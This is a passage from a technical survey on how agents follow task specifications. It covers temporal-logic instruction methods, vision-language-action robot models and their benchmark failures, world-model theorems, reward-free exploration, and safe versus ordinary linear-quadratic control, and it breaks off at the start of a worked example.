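If the agent has trained on three of these commands, the equation determines the vector for the fourth. Success on new pairs rose to 99.5 per cent. With analogies between numbers, an agent trained to repeat an action one, three or five times succeeded in 94.5 per cent of attempts to repeat it two, four, six or seven times, compared with 24.9 per cent without the analogies.

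Somebody has to choose the analogies, though. In another test, "interact with" meant picking up some kinds of object and transforming others into ice. The agent had no way to guess which group a new object belonged to, and its success rate was 2.2 per cent. The rate rose to 99.7 per cent when Oh and colleagues effectively gave the network the grouping by allowing analogies only within a group.

For lists of instructions, a second network called the controller keeps a pointer to the current instruction and passes commands to the trained skill. The agent trained on lists of four and completed 95 per cent of them. With lists of twenty, it completed 75 per cent when the instructions were familiar and 56 per cent when they were unseen. At the error rate it had on lists of four, it would complete about 77 per cent of lists five times as long ($0.95^5 \approx 0.77$), so that error rate explains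 nearly all of the drop to 75 per cent.

The controller can also interrupt a command. Boxes that gave extra reward appeared at random, and the agent learned to leave the pigs, deal with a box and then return. A version that could switch only after finishing a command completed 31 per cent of the short lists and none of the long ones, because it wasted time looking for boxes that had not appeared.

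Unlike a list, the subtask graphs of Sohn and colleagues leave the agent to work out the order of the subtasks. Always choosing the subtask with the largest immediate reward works badly, since some subtasks give a small reward now but block a larger one later. Sohn and colleagues replaced the graph's AND and OR conditions with smooth functions to calculate a score for how much each subtask would raise the total reward. Fetching firewood may give no reward itself, but it gets a positive score because it is a step towards the furnace. The agent's network first imitated a policy based on these scores, then improved by trial and error.

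On a scale where random choice scores 0 and the best possible order scores 1, the agent scored 0.82 on unseen graphs of the same shape as those in training. Its score fell to 0.53 on graphs with six layers instead of four. The greedy rule scored 0.16 and 0.23 respectively. The agent had a ready-made skill for every subtask, so these figures measure planning, not physical competence.

### What remains of a formula

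A plain list of commands has no place for a limit that applies throughout the task. *Linear temporal logic*, which Pnueli introduced in 1977 to reason about computer programs, does. The instruction "eventually reach A, then B, and always avoid C" becomes

$$\mathsf{F}(A\wedge\mathsf{F}B)\wedge\mathsf{G}\neg C,$$

where $\mathsf{F}$ means "eventually", $\mathsf{G}$ means "always", $\wedge$ means "and", and $\neg$ means "not". The letters A, B and C are symbols, each of which is true or false at every moment. For example, A could be true whenever the robot is in the kitchen. The English sentence leaves open whether the robot may pass through B on its way to A. The formula allows it, provided that the robot also visits B afterwards.

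*LTL2Action* (Vaezipoor, Li and colleagues, 2021) gives the policy the part of the formula still to be satisfied. After each step, a fixed procedure called *progression* rewrites the formula according to the symbols that are now true.

| Stage | Remaining formula | Symbol that advances the task | Symbol that violates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: nothing done | $\mathsf{F}(A\wedge\mathsf{F}B)\wedge\mathsf{G}\neg C$ | A | C |
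| 1: A reached | $\mathsf{F}B\wedge\mathsf{G}\neg C$ | B | C |
| 2: B reached after A | $\mathsf{G}\neg C$ | none | C |
| Failed | false | none | none |

These stages are the states of an *automaton*, a machine with finitely many states and a rule for moving between them. Its current state serves as the agent's memory. A robot in the hall should head for A if it has not been there yet and for B if it has, even though its camera may show the same picture both times. Vaezipoor and colleagues prove that a policy given the environment's state and the remaining formula can do as well as one given the whole history.

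In their training, an episode ends with a reward of 1 when the remaining formula becomes true, or −1 when it becomes false. This does not quite work for the example. Touching C makes the formula false, but nothing the robot does in a finite time can make "always avoid C" true, so it could earn −1 but never 1. One solution is to write

$$\neg C\;\mathsf{U}\;\big(A\wedge(\neg C\;\mathsf{U}\;B)\big),$$

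where $\mathsf{U}$ means "until". This formula becomes true when the robot reaches B, but from then on the robot may touch C.

A *Büchi automaton* keeps the limit permanent because it applies to runs that never end. It accepts a run that visits accepting states infinitely often. In the example, stage 2 is the accepting state. If the agent earns a reward for every step it spends there, it loses all later rewards when it touches C.

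### Training on pieces of formulas

A formula can be new to the agent even when all of its steps are familiar. *DeepLTL* (Jackermeier and Abate, 2024) trains a policy on random sequences in which each step names something to reach and something to avoid. The example becomes "reach A while avoiding C, then reach B while avoiding C". At test time, ordinary software converts the user's formula into an automaton and finds the paths through it that satisfy the formula. Each path gives a sequence, and the policy follows the one that a learned value function scores highest. If the user asks for green or yellow but never blue, and blue lies next to green, the agent can choose yellow.

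DeepLTL discounts rewards so that the agent finishes quickly, and Jackermeier and Abate acknowledge that this can slightly reduce the chance of satisfying the formula. Suppose that $\gamma=0.99$, a safe route takes 100 steps, and a short cut takes 50 but touches C one time in twenty. The safe route is worth $0.99^{100}\approx0.37$ times the reward for finishing, and the short cut is worth $0.95\times0.99^{50}\approx0.57$ times as much as that reward. The agent therefore takes the short cut, even though the formula requires it always to avoid C.

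In *One Subgoal at a Time*, Guo, Işık and colleagues (2025) give the policy only the current subgoal. Their method, GenZ-LTL, treats the "avoid" part as a constraint instead of making it part of the reward. They compared it with LTL2Action, DeepLTL and two other methods. GCRL-LTL picks a sequence of subgoals by a rule of thumb, and RAD-embeddings learns task vectors for whole automata. The table gives average percentages for unseen formulas in a simulated world of coloured zones. Runs that neither satisfied nor violated the formula ran out of time.

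| Method | Success, four formulas from the DeepLTL paper | Violation | Success, four more complex formulas | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | 57 | 17 | 12 | 17 |
| GCRL-LTL | 88 | 5 | 70 | 9 |
| DeepLTL | 91 | 4 | 87 | 3 |
| RAD-embeddings | 94 | 4 | 70 | 0 |
| GenZ-LTL | 99 | 1 | 98 | 1 |

On the more complex formulas, RAD-embeddings almost never broke a rule but left nearly a third of the tasks unfinished. DeepLTL's violation rate was low on these formulas but rose sharply on tasks that never end, such as repeatedly visiting several zones while always avoiding another. Even a small risk at each step can become a large one over a long enough run. In three such tests, with episodes ten times as long as those in training, DeepLTL violated the formula in 39, 38 and 13 per cent of runs, compared with 7, 3 and 3 per cent for GenZ-LTL.

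### Looking ahead and learning more symbols

Guo and colleagues were testing their own method, so a comparison by its competitors is useful. In *Jaxolotl*, Jackermeier, Cloete and Abate (2026) rebuilt six methods in one framework and trained each ten times. Three of the six, DeepLTL, StructLTL and SemLTL, come from their own group. *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (Abate, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2026) introduced SemLTL, which derives its task vectors from structured information attached to the automaton's states. The table gives average success rates in per cent on tasks that can be finished.

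| Method | Coloured zones | Robot arm | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | 43 | 4 | 34 |
| GCRL-LTL | 93 | 55 | not applicable |
| DeepLTL | 92 | 51 | 80 |
| SemLTL | 83 | 51 | 83 |
| StructLTL | 95 | 94 | 96 |
| GenZ-LTL | 100 | 100 | not applicable |
| GenZ-LTL with full observations | 96 | 45 | 84 |

The comparison confirms GenZ-LTL's high scores, and the last row shows that many of them come from how it simplifies its input. GenZ-LTL normally reduces what the robot senses to two sets of distances, one to the thing it should reach and one to the nearest thing it should avoid. These don't include colour, so "reach green, avoid blue" and "reach blue, avoid green" are the same task for the network. This makes most new formulas easy. But an engineer has to write the reduction by hand, and it works only if the sensors provide separate readings for each symbol, which they don't in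 the warehouse.

Working on one step at a time also makes the agent *myopic*. In one test, the agent must choose between two one-way conveyor belts. Both pass the early targets, but only one leads to the last. GenZ-LTL and GCRL-LTL succeeded half the time, which is no better than always taking the same belt. Most methods that receive the whole task kept high success rates with sequences of up to 32 targets. In another test, entering a purple zone removed all the green zones for the rest of the episode. StructLTL succeeded in 92.7 per cent of runs, DeepLTL in 83.6 and GenZ-LTL in 70.0. SemLTL succeeded in only 67.5 per cent although it receives the whole task, so a policy evidently does not always learn to use that information.

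Larger vocabularies can also make these methods fail. Jackermeier and colleagues trained the robot arm with more and more symbols but kept the test tasks the same. StructLTL did well with up to nine symbols and then declined sharply. With eleven, still a very small vocabulary for a household robot, GCRL-LTL and the version of GenZ-LTL with full observations had lost most of their success. Only GenZ-LTL with its hand-written reduction was unaffected. No method in the comparison could look ahead, cope with many symbols and also do without such preprocessing.

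### Who supplies the symbols?

A formula about A, B and C is useful only if something can detect when each of them is true. A *labelling function* does this by listing the symbols that are true in each state. An engineer has to choose the symbols before training and provide a detector for each. All six methods in *Jaxolotl* assume an accurate labelling function with access to the simulator's internal state, which a real robot does not have. If the detector for C fails, the automaton stays in the same state, and the robot can walk through C and still record a success.

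In *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization*, Pannacci, Fanti and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to recognise the symbols from images. The agent receives the formula, the images and a final reward, but no labels for the images. A network guesses which symbol each image shows, and the automaton uses these guesses to predict the reward. Training corrects the guesses that led to wrong predictions. For example, if the task is to fetch an egg, then a pickaxe, then go to a door, all while avoiding lava, and the episode ends with −1, the last image probably showed lava.

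A single task may not be enough to identify the symbols. If the agent only had to collect the egg and the pickaxe in either order, a network that confused the two would still predict every reward correctly. Pannacci and colleagues therefore trained on 10,000 formulas. In a grid world, their agent's average return on avoidance tasks was 0.990, compared with 0.992 for an agent given the true symbols. On longer sequences than in training, their agent's return was 0.767 and the other agent's was 0.745. The return is the success rate minus the violation rate, so a return of 0.767 could mean that almost 12 per cent of episodes ended in lava.

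In a second world, which had continuous movement, no agent learned the avoidance tasks, including the one given the true symbols. The network still identified symbols with over 95 per cent accuracy, so recognising a hazard was not enough to learn to avoid it. In the grid world, the network had learned faster on avoidance tasks because each violation produces an informative reward. The agent therefore learned to recognise hazards such as lava by entering them, which would be unacceptable outside a simulator.

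Another way to make the vocabulary more flexible is to give symbols parameters. *PlatoLTL* (Cloete, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2026) treats each symbol as an instance of a general predicate and passes its parameters to the policy. The agent can then apply what it has learned about being near things to both "within two metres of the crate" and "within three metres of the crate", although somebody still has to define the predicates.

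### From a sentence to a movement

A *vision-language-action model* needs no list of symbols. It starts as a model trained on pictures and text, then learns from recorded robot movements to output motion. Brohan and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced the term in 2023 with their model RT-2. RT-2 divides the camera image into patches, turns the patches and the words of the instruction into lists of numbers, and processes them together in a transformer. It outputs a string of whole numbers from 0 to 255, which encode the arm's change of position, its rotation and the state of the gripper. If a coordinate covers 20 centimetres, neighbouring values are about 0.8 millimetres apart. The robot makes this small movement, takes another picture and repeats the cycle.

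Brohan and colleagues wrote robot actions as text so that they could train RT-2 on robot recordings and web data together. RT-2 succeeded in about 62 per cent of tests with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and surroundings, compared with 32 per cent for its predecessor. It applied movements from its robot recordings to new things, much as the Minecraft agent applied "pick up" to a new animal, but it learned no new movements from the web data.

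Later models produce smoother motion. Physical Intelligence's π0 (2024) uses flow matching, the technique in *Vintix II*, to generate a short burst of continuous movements at up to 50 per second. Its successor π0.5 (2025) first writes a subtask in words, such as picking up a plate, and then generates the movement. The company tested it on cleaning kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5 (2025) uses one model to plan in words and another to move the robot. This resembles the controller and skill of 2017, but uses ordinary language to connect them.

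### Does the robot use the sentence?

Vision-language-action models learn mainly by imitating a demonstrator's action $a$, given the image $o$ and the instruction $x$. Suppose that every training scene comes with only one instruction. Then

$$p(a\mid o,x)=p(a\mid o),$$

and a policy that ignores the instruction can fit the data perfectly. If a drawer was open in every demonstration of "put the bowl in the drawer", an open drawer may be enough to trigger the movement. A test in the same scenes with the same instructions cannot reveal the problem.

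Much of the field measures progress with *LIBERO* (Liu et al., 2023), a benchmark of simulated household tasks, and leading models succeed in over 90 per cent of its standard tests. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou et al., 2025) altered the objects, starting positions, instructions and surroundings, and success fell to 0 per cent in its generalised setting. The robots still made grasping movements when an irrelevant item replaced the target object, and their actions stayed the same when the instruction was corrupted or consisted of meaningless text.

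In *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), Fei and colleagues found similar weaknesses. Modest changes to the camera angle or the robot's starting position reduced success from 95 per cent to below 30 per cent. Rewording the instruction made little difference. Further experiments indicated that the models tended to ignore the instruction completely, so this result is not evidence that they understood paraphrases.

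This is strong evidence that a robot can score highly on LIBERO without following instructions. It is weaker evidence about vision-language-action models in general, because the models had been adapted to a small set of demonstrations. Training on many different requests in the same kitchen should make it harder for a model to ignore the request. One can test whether a robot follows instructions by keeping the scene fixed and changing only the request. If the scene allows ten equally likely tasks, a robot that ignores the request will do the right one about 10 per cent of the time.

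### The prompt as a task specification

A language-model agent fits the same formal setting. In the customer-management experiment of Slutzky and colleagues, the task specification $x$ is the prompt. The observation $o_t$ is the text of the current web page, and the action $a_t$ is a command such as clicking a button or filling in a field. For an agent that works in a terminal, the observation is the terminal's output and the action is the next line to run. The policy is

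$$\pi(a_t\mid x,\,o_1,a_1,\dots,a_{t-1},o_t),$$

and the model computes it as it computes any text, by assigning a probability to each next piece of the command.

Like the quadcopter, the agent is task-conditioned, because changing the prompt changes its policy without changing its weights. How far its skill transfers between kinds of software depends on its training.

In temporal logic, a separate automaton records that the agent has reached A and must still avoid C. A language-model agent has no automaton, so it has to work this out from the history each time it acts. A limit in the prompt, such as "do not contact the customer", has no special status in the formula above. It is one sentence in a context that grows with every page the agent opens. The pages are also text, so nothing in the form of the input separates the user's request from a sentence on a web page that looks like a request.

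### Precision and coverage

When an instruction is written as a logical formula, software can use a labelling function to check automatically whether any run satisfied it. Vaezipoor and colleagues could therefore draw on as many as $10^{39}$ different tasks without writing a reward for each. They contrast this with natural language, where people had to collect instructions and matching reward functions by hand for every environment. Pre-training on text has since removed much of the need to teach language that way, but a person or a program still has to judge whether the agent carried out the request.

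To write a temporal logic formula, the user has to settle questions that a sentence leaves open. "Go to the kitchen and the study" may or may not mean that the kitchen comes first. If "Don't enter the kitchen until the floor is dry" is translated directly with $\mathsf{U}$, the formula also requires the floor to become dry at some point, because standard temporal logic defines "until" that way. If the floor stays wet forever, a robot that waits outside violates the formula, which is surely not what the speaker meant. A person would resolve both cases from context, and a language model often can too, but it may resolve them wrongly without anyone noticing.

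A temporal logic formula can refer only to things for which someone has defined a symbol. Without a symbol for the cat, no formula can require the robot to keep away from it. Natural-language instructions can mention the cat, a cup of tea or disturbing the neighbours without such definitions, and a model trained on text will have learned something about what each involves. However, the LIBERO tests show that a robot can accept a sentence as input without its movements depending on that sentence.

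Jackermeier and Abate point to work that automatically translates many natural-language instructions into formal ones. A user could then give an instruction in ordinary language and get an automaton that tracks the task. The translation may be wrong, but the user or an auditor can inspect the formula before the robot moves. Translation does not add to the vocabulary, so a request about the cat would still need a cat detector.

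## What an agent must have learned to handle unseen tasks

Actions have the same effects in every task, which helps the agent however its task is specified. For example, the agent can learn a *world model*, which predicts where each action leads, and plan with it. Forward-backward networks do something close to this, whereas vision-language-action models such as RT-2 have no explicit world model. The roboticist Rodney Brooks defended agents without models in 1991, arguing that the world is its own best model.

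### Competence at many goals requires a world model

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent of any design must learn a world model to do well on a wide enough range of goals. They assume that the world has finitely many states and at least two actions, that the agent observes the whole state and can get from any state to any other, and that the probability $P_{ss'}(a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to $s'$ never changes.

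The goals are simple temporal-logic instructions, such as reaching one state eventually and another at the next step, and can include alternatives joined by "or". A goal's *depth* $n$ is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. For every goal up to depth $n$, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. If $\delta=0.2$ and the best possible chance is 50 per cent, the agent's chance must be at least 40 per cent.

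The agent's choices then determine an estimate $\hat P$ of every transition probability, with an error of at most

$$\big|\hat P_{ss'}(a)-P_{ss'}(a)\big|\le\sqrt{\frac{2\,P_{ss'}(a)\,\big(1-P_{ss'}(a)\big)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For a transition with probability 0.7 and $\delta=0.2$, the error bound is 0.16 at depth 21 and 0.016 at depth 2,001. Even with $\delta=0.9$, it is below 0.05 at depth 2,001. So even an agent that performs far below the optimum must have an accurate model if it stays within its limit $\delta$ on very long goals.

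### Extracting the model from choices

Suppose a door sticks and opens on 70 per cent of pushes. A tester lets a robot choose between two goals. The first is to beep, then push the door on ten separate visits and have it open at most $k$ times. The second is to flash a light, then push the door on ten separate visits and have it open more than $k$ times. After its first action, the robot can't influence how often the door opens, so it should choose the goal whose outcome is more likely.

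The tester repeats the question with increasing values of $k$. At $k=6$, the chance of more than six successes is 0.65, so a perfect robot flashes its light. At $k=7$, the chance of at most seven is 0.62, so it beeps. The first beep comes at the median number of successes, which is 7, and the tester estimates the probability as $(7-\tfrac12)/10=0.65$. With a hundred pushes, the first beep would come at $k=70$ and the estimate would be 0.695.

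An imperfect robot may switch slightly too early or too late. If $\delta=0.5$, the performance bound requires it to switch between $k=6$ and $k=8$, so the estimate lies between 0.55 and 0.75. The tester needs only the robot's first action for each $k$, which a copy of the policy can provide without any doors being pushed.

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of this procedure in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random movement, and with goals of depth 50, the average error of the extracted probabilities fell from 0.157 to 0.034. Every agent failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the estimates were still good on average. However, these agents planned with an explicit world model, so the experiment shows that the extraction works but doesn't test whether an agent without a built-in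 model would develop one.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem does not cover goals that the agent has to achieve in a single step. To open a door in one step, the robot only has to know whether a push or a pull is more likely to work. It would push whether the probabilities were 0.7 for a push and 0.2 for a pull, or 0.9 and 0.1. Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect performance on such *myopic* goals places no limits on any transition probability.

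Rare events can also be missing from the model. If a floorboard gives way once in a thousand steps, it will most likely hold for fifty steps. The robot would give the same answers in the door test if the board never gave way, and the tester would need about 700 steps to detect the difference. Competence at ordinary tasks may therefore require little knowledge of rare accidents.

How much the result implies about real agents depends on which goals they can handle. The proof requires competence only at a small set of either-or goals like those in the door test. But few users would ask a robot to open a door at most seven times out of ten, and an agent could fail at such goals while still being useful for almost everything people do ask. Richens and colleagues suspect that other sets of simple tasks would also suffice, which would make the theorem apply more widely, but they leave finding them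 to future work.

The theorem also assumes that the agent can observe its whole environment, but a household robot can't see inside closed cupboards. The theorem doesn't establish what such an agent must learn about the things it can't observe, or that an agent uses its model to plan. The policy as a whole contains the model's information, in the sense that someone who could query the policy freely could work it out.

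This is still a stronger result than the "good regulator theorem" of Conant and Ashby (1970), which people often cite for the same conclusion. Richens and colleagues point out that under the older theorem, a policy would count as a model even if it took the same action in every state.

Adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new tasks. This follows from combining the result for new tasks with earlier work by Richens and Everitt (2024), which showed that an agent must have learned a *causal* model if it adapts to enough changes in its environment. Suppose a stove and its warning light always come on together. A robot can do any task in that kitchen without knowing whether the stove controls the light or the light's circuit controls the stove, but the difference matters if somebody removes the bulb.

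The procedure could be useful to an auditor because it needs no access to the agent's weights. If we instead assume that the agent acts almost optimally according to its own model, which may be wrong, the procedure extracts what the agent expects to happen rather than what really happens. But a model of consequences doesn't include which consequences the user would mind.

### Exploring before the reward is known

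An agent can learn a world model only from experience that covers the relevant parts of the world. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2020) studies how much experience this takes. The agent first explores for a number of episodes without a reward. It then receives a reward function, which an adversary may have chosen, and must compute a nearly optimal policy from the recorded data alone.

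For a world with $S$ states and $A$ actions, the number of episodes needed to get within $\varepsilon$ of the best return grows as

$$\frac{S^2A}{\varepsilon^2}\ \text{for any later reward},\qquad \frac{SA}{\varepsilon^2}\ \text{for one known reward},$$

leaving out logarithms and factors that depend on the length of an episode. Jin and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can avoid the factor $S^2A$. With 100 states, preparing for every reward takes on the order of a hundred times as much exploration as preparing for one.

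The extra factor comes from how accurately the agent must know the results of each action. Suppose an action leads to one of 100 states with equal probability, and the agent has tried it 1,000 times. If a reward fixed in advance gives +1 in half of the states and −1 in the others, the agent's estimate of the average reward is typically wrong by about 0.025, because errors for different states mostly cancel. An adversary who has seen the data can give +1 in every state that came up less often than expected and −1 in every state that came up more often. The errors then add up to about 0.25. Reducing the total to 0.025 takes a hundred times as many tries.

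An agent needs less exploration when the set of possible rewards is limited. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) cites a bound for $N$ candidate rewards that grows only as $SA\log N$, so the bound for a million candidates is only twice the bound for a thousand. Structure in the world can remove the extra exploration needed when the reward isn't known in advance. *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (2022) studies worlds in which rewards and transitions are linear in a known set of features, so the agent doesn't have to learn about each state separately.

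These results assume that the agent explores well, which is difficult for a robot. The agent must reach every state that some later task could make important, including states it would rarely enter by chance. In *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Armengol Urpí and colleagues (2026) trained a forward-backward agent to control a four-legged robot without existing recordings. When the agent explored by following random task vectors, its data became less varied, its performance on new tasks got worse, and the robot dragged its feet. Adding a term that favoured natural movement fixed the dragging but reduced variety and performance further, perhaps because standing still scored well on that term.

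Their remedy is to estimate how often the agent has visited each kind of state and send it more often to the rare ones. This improved its results on the simulated test tasks, and the resulting policies ran on a physical robot without further training. The agent still explores only what its current policies can reach, so it may be slow to discover a skill that needs several unfamiliar movements in a row.

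### Choosing the tasks to practise

Varied data are not enough if the agent practises on uninformative tasks. Successor-feature and forward-backward agents usually train on task vectors $z$ drawn uniformly from all directions in $d$ dimensions. Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026), in *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling*, argue that most of these directions hardly distinguish good policies from bad ones. If $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_d$ measure how much achievable behaviour varies along each of $d$ perpendicular directions, then the variance in return between policies is, on average over random tasks,

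$$\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\lambda_i.$$

Suppose a robot's policies differ only in speed and height, with a variance of 1 in each. If those are the only two features, the variance in reward between policies, averaged over random tasks, is 1. Adding 48 features describing things that no policy can change lowers this average to 0.04, because most of a random task vector's weight falls on those 48. Multiplying every reward by five would restore the variance, but would also magnify the effect of errors in the learned features.

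Bendib and colleagues therefore make tasks from the recorded data. They take a stretch of recorded movement $\tau$, add up its discounted features and scale the result to length 1:

$$z_\tau=\frac{\sum_t\gamma^t\phi(s_t)}{\big\lVert\sum_t\gamma^t\phi(s_t)\big\rVert}.$$

This task vector gives that stretch of movement the highest return of any task vector of length 1, so a recording of a fast run becomes a task that rewards running fast. The change improved zero-shot performance by an average of 20 per cent across the benchmarks and methods tested.

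The theory behind forward-backward representations calls for training vectors that cover every direction, but vectors taken only from recordings may not. If every recording shows a robot moving forwards, none of them produces the task of moving backwards. Bendib and colleagues note that benchmark tasks usually ask for plausible movements of the kind likely to appear in recordings, which favours their method. A mixture of recorded and random tasks might work better for more unusual requests.

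### Which training domains help a language-model agent?

Developers of language-model agents face a similar choice, because they can build realistic training environments for only a few kinds of work. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 8 billion weights on one of four text environments and tested it on all four. In WebShop, the agent must find a suitable product in an online shop. Sokoban is a puzzle about pushing a box without getting it stuck. ALFWorld consists of household tasks, and SciWorld of laboratory experiments.

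The base model could do almost nothing in SciWorld, so Liu and colleagues first gave it example episodes from every environment except Sokoban. They then ran 150 steps of reinforcement learning, repeated each experiment three times and averaged the last four saved versions of the model. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Trained on | WebShop | Sokoban | ALFWorld | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
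| Examples only | 38.3 | 14.1 | 21.9 | 18.0 |
| WebShop | 67.0 | 9.0 | 17.0 | 13.8 |
| Sokoban | 34.0 | 49.8 | 20.0 | 13.0 |
| ALFWorld | 30.5 | 9.8 | 82.5 | 10.0 |
| SciWorld | 35.8 | 12.0 | 19.8 | 38.2 |

Training on any one environment made the agent worse in the other three, so a "good" training environment here is one that lowers performance less. SciWorld lowered it the least and ALFWorld the most. Liu and colleagues attribute this to how much information each state contains, which they measure by its length in characters, and to how long the agent needs to finish a task. Sokoban's states averaged 3,114 characters and ALFWorld's 1,572.

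Liu and colleagues also conclude that resemblance between domains matters little, since training on the abstract Sokoban puzzle preserved more skill in SciWorld than training on ALFWorld, which resembles SciWorld much more closely. This comparison is fragile, because after 300 steps of training on Sokoban, success in SciWorld fell to 9.7 per cent, about the same as after ALFWorld. With only four domains, many other differences between them could also explain the ranking, and they call this part of their evidence indicative.

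Better evidence comes from a direct intervention that added irrelevant text to the states in half of the training episodes, such as a monitor in the ALFWorld house that displays a random shopping page. The combined success rate in the other environments rose in all six comparisons, by 6 to 33 per cent. The effect on individual environments was less consistent. In one comparison, adding the text to ALFWorld training raised the agent's success rate at WebShop from 15.2 to 23.8 per cent but lowered it at Sokoban from 14.0 to 11.2 per cent.

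Step-by-step reasoning had a larger effect. When Liu and colleagues turned it off during ALFWorld training and testing, success in WebShop fell from 30.5 to 1.0 per cent. In another run, turning it off raised success in ALFWorld from 73 to 77 per cent but cut success in WebShop from 15.2 to 0.8 per cent. The agent had probably learned shortcuts that work only in ALFWorld, and the problem could not be seen from its score there. But agents trained on WebShop did better at Sokoban without reasoning.

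The initial examples limited the loss of skill in the domains they covered. After Sokoban training, success in WebShop fell from 34.4 to 15.0 per cent in a model without the examples, but only from 38.3 to 34.0 in the model that had them. The pattern reversed in Sokoban, which the examples did not cover. After ALFWorld training, Sokoban success rose from 12.5 to 14.0 per cent in the model without the examples, but fell from 14.1 to 9.8 in the model that had them. Broad preparation may therefore make an agent look robust on the tasks its developer thought of, while it loses skill on others.

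### One controller that is not told its task

So far the agent has received its task or could infer it. Control theory also studies a single controller that must handle every task without knowing which one it faces. In a *linear-quadratic* problem, the next state is a linear function of the current state and action, and the cost is a sum of squares. *Multitask LQG Control* (Toso, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) analyses a family of such problems with random disturbances and noisy, incomplete measurements. The controller applies one fixed linear rule to its recent measurements and actions.

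A small example shows how much performance such a controller can lose. A quadcopter hovers at a distance $x$ from its station, and gusts with a variance of 1 push it around. At each step it corrects a fraction $K$ of the distance. One user cares about position and has the cost $x^2+u^2$, where $u$ is the size of the correction. Another cares mostly about the battery and has the cost $0.01x^2+u^2$. The best $K$ is 0.62 for the first user and 0.10 for the second. The single $K$ that minimises their average cost is 0.50, which raises the first user's cost to 3 per cent above its minimum and the second's to more than three times its minimum.

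In general, with $C(K,\theta)$ as the cost of rule $K$ on task $\theta$,

$$\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\min_K C(K,\theta)\big]\;\le\;\min_K\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[C(K,\theta)\big].$$

A controller that knows its task could achieve the left-hand side, while a shared controller can achieve only the right-hand side. Toso and colleagues bound how far the shared controller falls short of the best one for each task. The bound grows with the differences between the tasks' gradients, which measure how changes to the controller affect performance on each task. Their guarantee for unseen tasks drawn from the same distribution also depends on these differences. Sharing helps when the controller learns from trial data, because averaging over more tasks reduces the noise in its learning steps.

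If the tasks differ too much, there may be no single rule that works for all of them. Suppose the same command moves one machine left and another right, and both drift away from their target positions when left alone. A rule that steadies one machine will then push the other further away. A task-conditioned controller can use a different rule for each machine, but for an unseen task it has to work out the rule from the task specification. This is harder when the best rule changes sharply from one task to the next.

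## Why safe execution generalises less well than execution

Slutzky and colleagues argue that the best behaviour changes more sharply from task to task when an agent also has to be safe, so the map from a task to its safe execution is more complex than the map to its execution alone. *Execution* here means accomplishing the task, whether or not safely. They divide safety into *risk avoidance*, which means keeping out of states known to be dangerous, such as a restricted area, and *risk handling*, which means coping with a disturbance once it occurs, such as a gust of wind. If they are right, an agent can behave safely on every training task and still behave unsafely on new ones.

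Suppose a quadcopter's target is two metres ahead, and a high wall stands halfway between them, extending one metre to each side. If the target moves from one centimetre left of centre to one centimetre right, the shortest route switches from one end of the wall to the other, and the initial heading changes by 90 degrees. Without the wall, it would change by about half a degree.

### Steepness and the number of examples

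The *Lipschitz constant* of a map $f$ is the largest change in its output relative to the change in its input:

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)=\sup_{\theta_1\neq\theta_2}\frac{\lVert f(\theta_1)-f(\theta_2)\rVert_F}{\lVert\theta_1-\theta_2\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For a curve on a graph, this is the steepest slope between any two points. It is infinite for the route around the wall, because the heading jumps.

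A steep map from tasks to outputs can be harder to learn because each example constrains the outputs for nearby tasks less. Suppose a learner knows the right output for tasks spaced 0.1 apart on a line. A task halfway between two examples is 0.05 from each, so its right output differs from theirs by at most 0.05 if the slope is at most 1, but by up to 0.55 if the slope can be 11. Reducing that maximum difference to 0.05 takes 11 times as many examples on a line, and $11^3=1{,}331$ times as many if the tasks are positions in three-dimensional space.

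These are worst cases. A learner that assumes a line is straight can learn it from two examples, however steep it is. The Lipschitz constant therefore sets an upper limit on the error but does not predict its actual size. Slutzky and colleagues acknowledge that they use the constant as a stand-in for generalisation and rely on earlier theory to connect the two.

### Two controllers for the same task

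They prove their theoretical result for linear-quadratic control, the type of problem in which Toso and colleagues studied a single controller for all tasks. Here the controller knows its task. The state changes according to

$$x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t+Dw_t,$$

where $A$ describes what the state does on its own, $B$ the effect of the action $u_t$, and $D$ the effect of a disturbance $w_t$. The reward at each step is $-x_t^\top Qx_t-u_t^\top Ru_t$. The matrix $Q$ is the task, and it specifies how much each kind of deviation from zero matters. The matrix $R$ sets the cost of acting and is the same for every task.

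The ordinary controller treats disturbances as random, with an average of zero. Its best action is $u_t=K_{\text{unsafe}}(Q)\,x_t$, which engineers call the linear-quadratic regulator. To find it, write $N=B^\top PA$ and $S=R+B^\top PB$ for a symmetric matrix $P$ that is still unknown. One solves the first of these equations for $P$ and substitutes the result into the second:

$$P=Q+A^\top PA-N^\top S^{-1}N,\qquad K_{\text{unsafe}}(Q)=-S^{-1}N.$$

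The safe controller assumes that an adversary chooses the disturbances, subject to a limit on their total energy $\sum_t\lVert w_t\rVert^2$. It minimises the worst possible cost per unit of energy:

$$\sup_{w}\;\frac{\sum_t\big(x_t^\top Qx_t+u_t^\top Ru_t\big)}{\sum_t\lVert w_t\rVert^2}.$$

Control theorists call this *H-infinity robustness*, a form of risk handling. The best action is again a matrix times the state, $u_t=K_{\text{safe}}(Q)\,x_t$. We can derive both controllers from theory for every $Q$ and compare how sharply each changes with the task.

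### One dimension by hand

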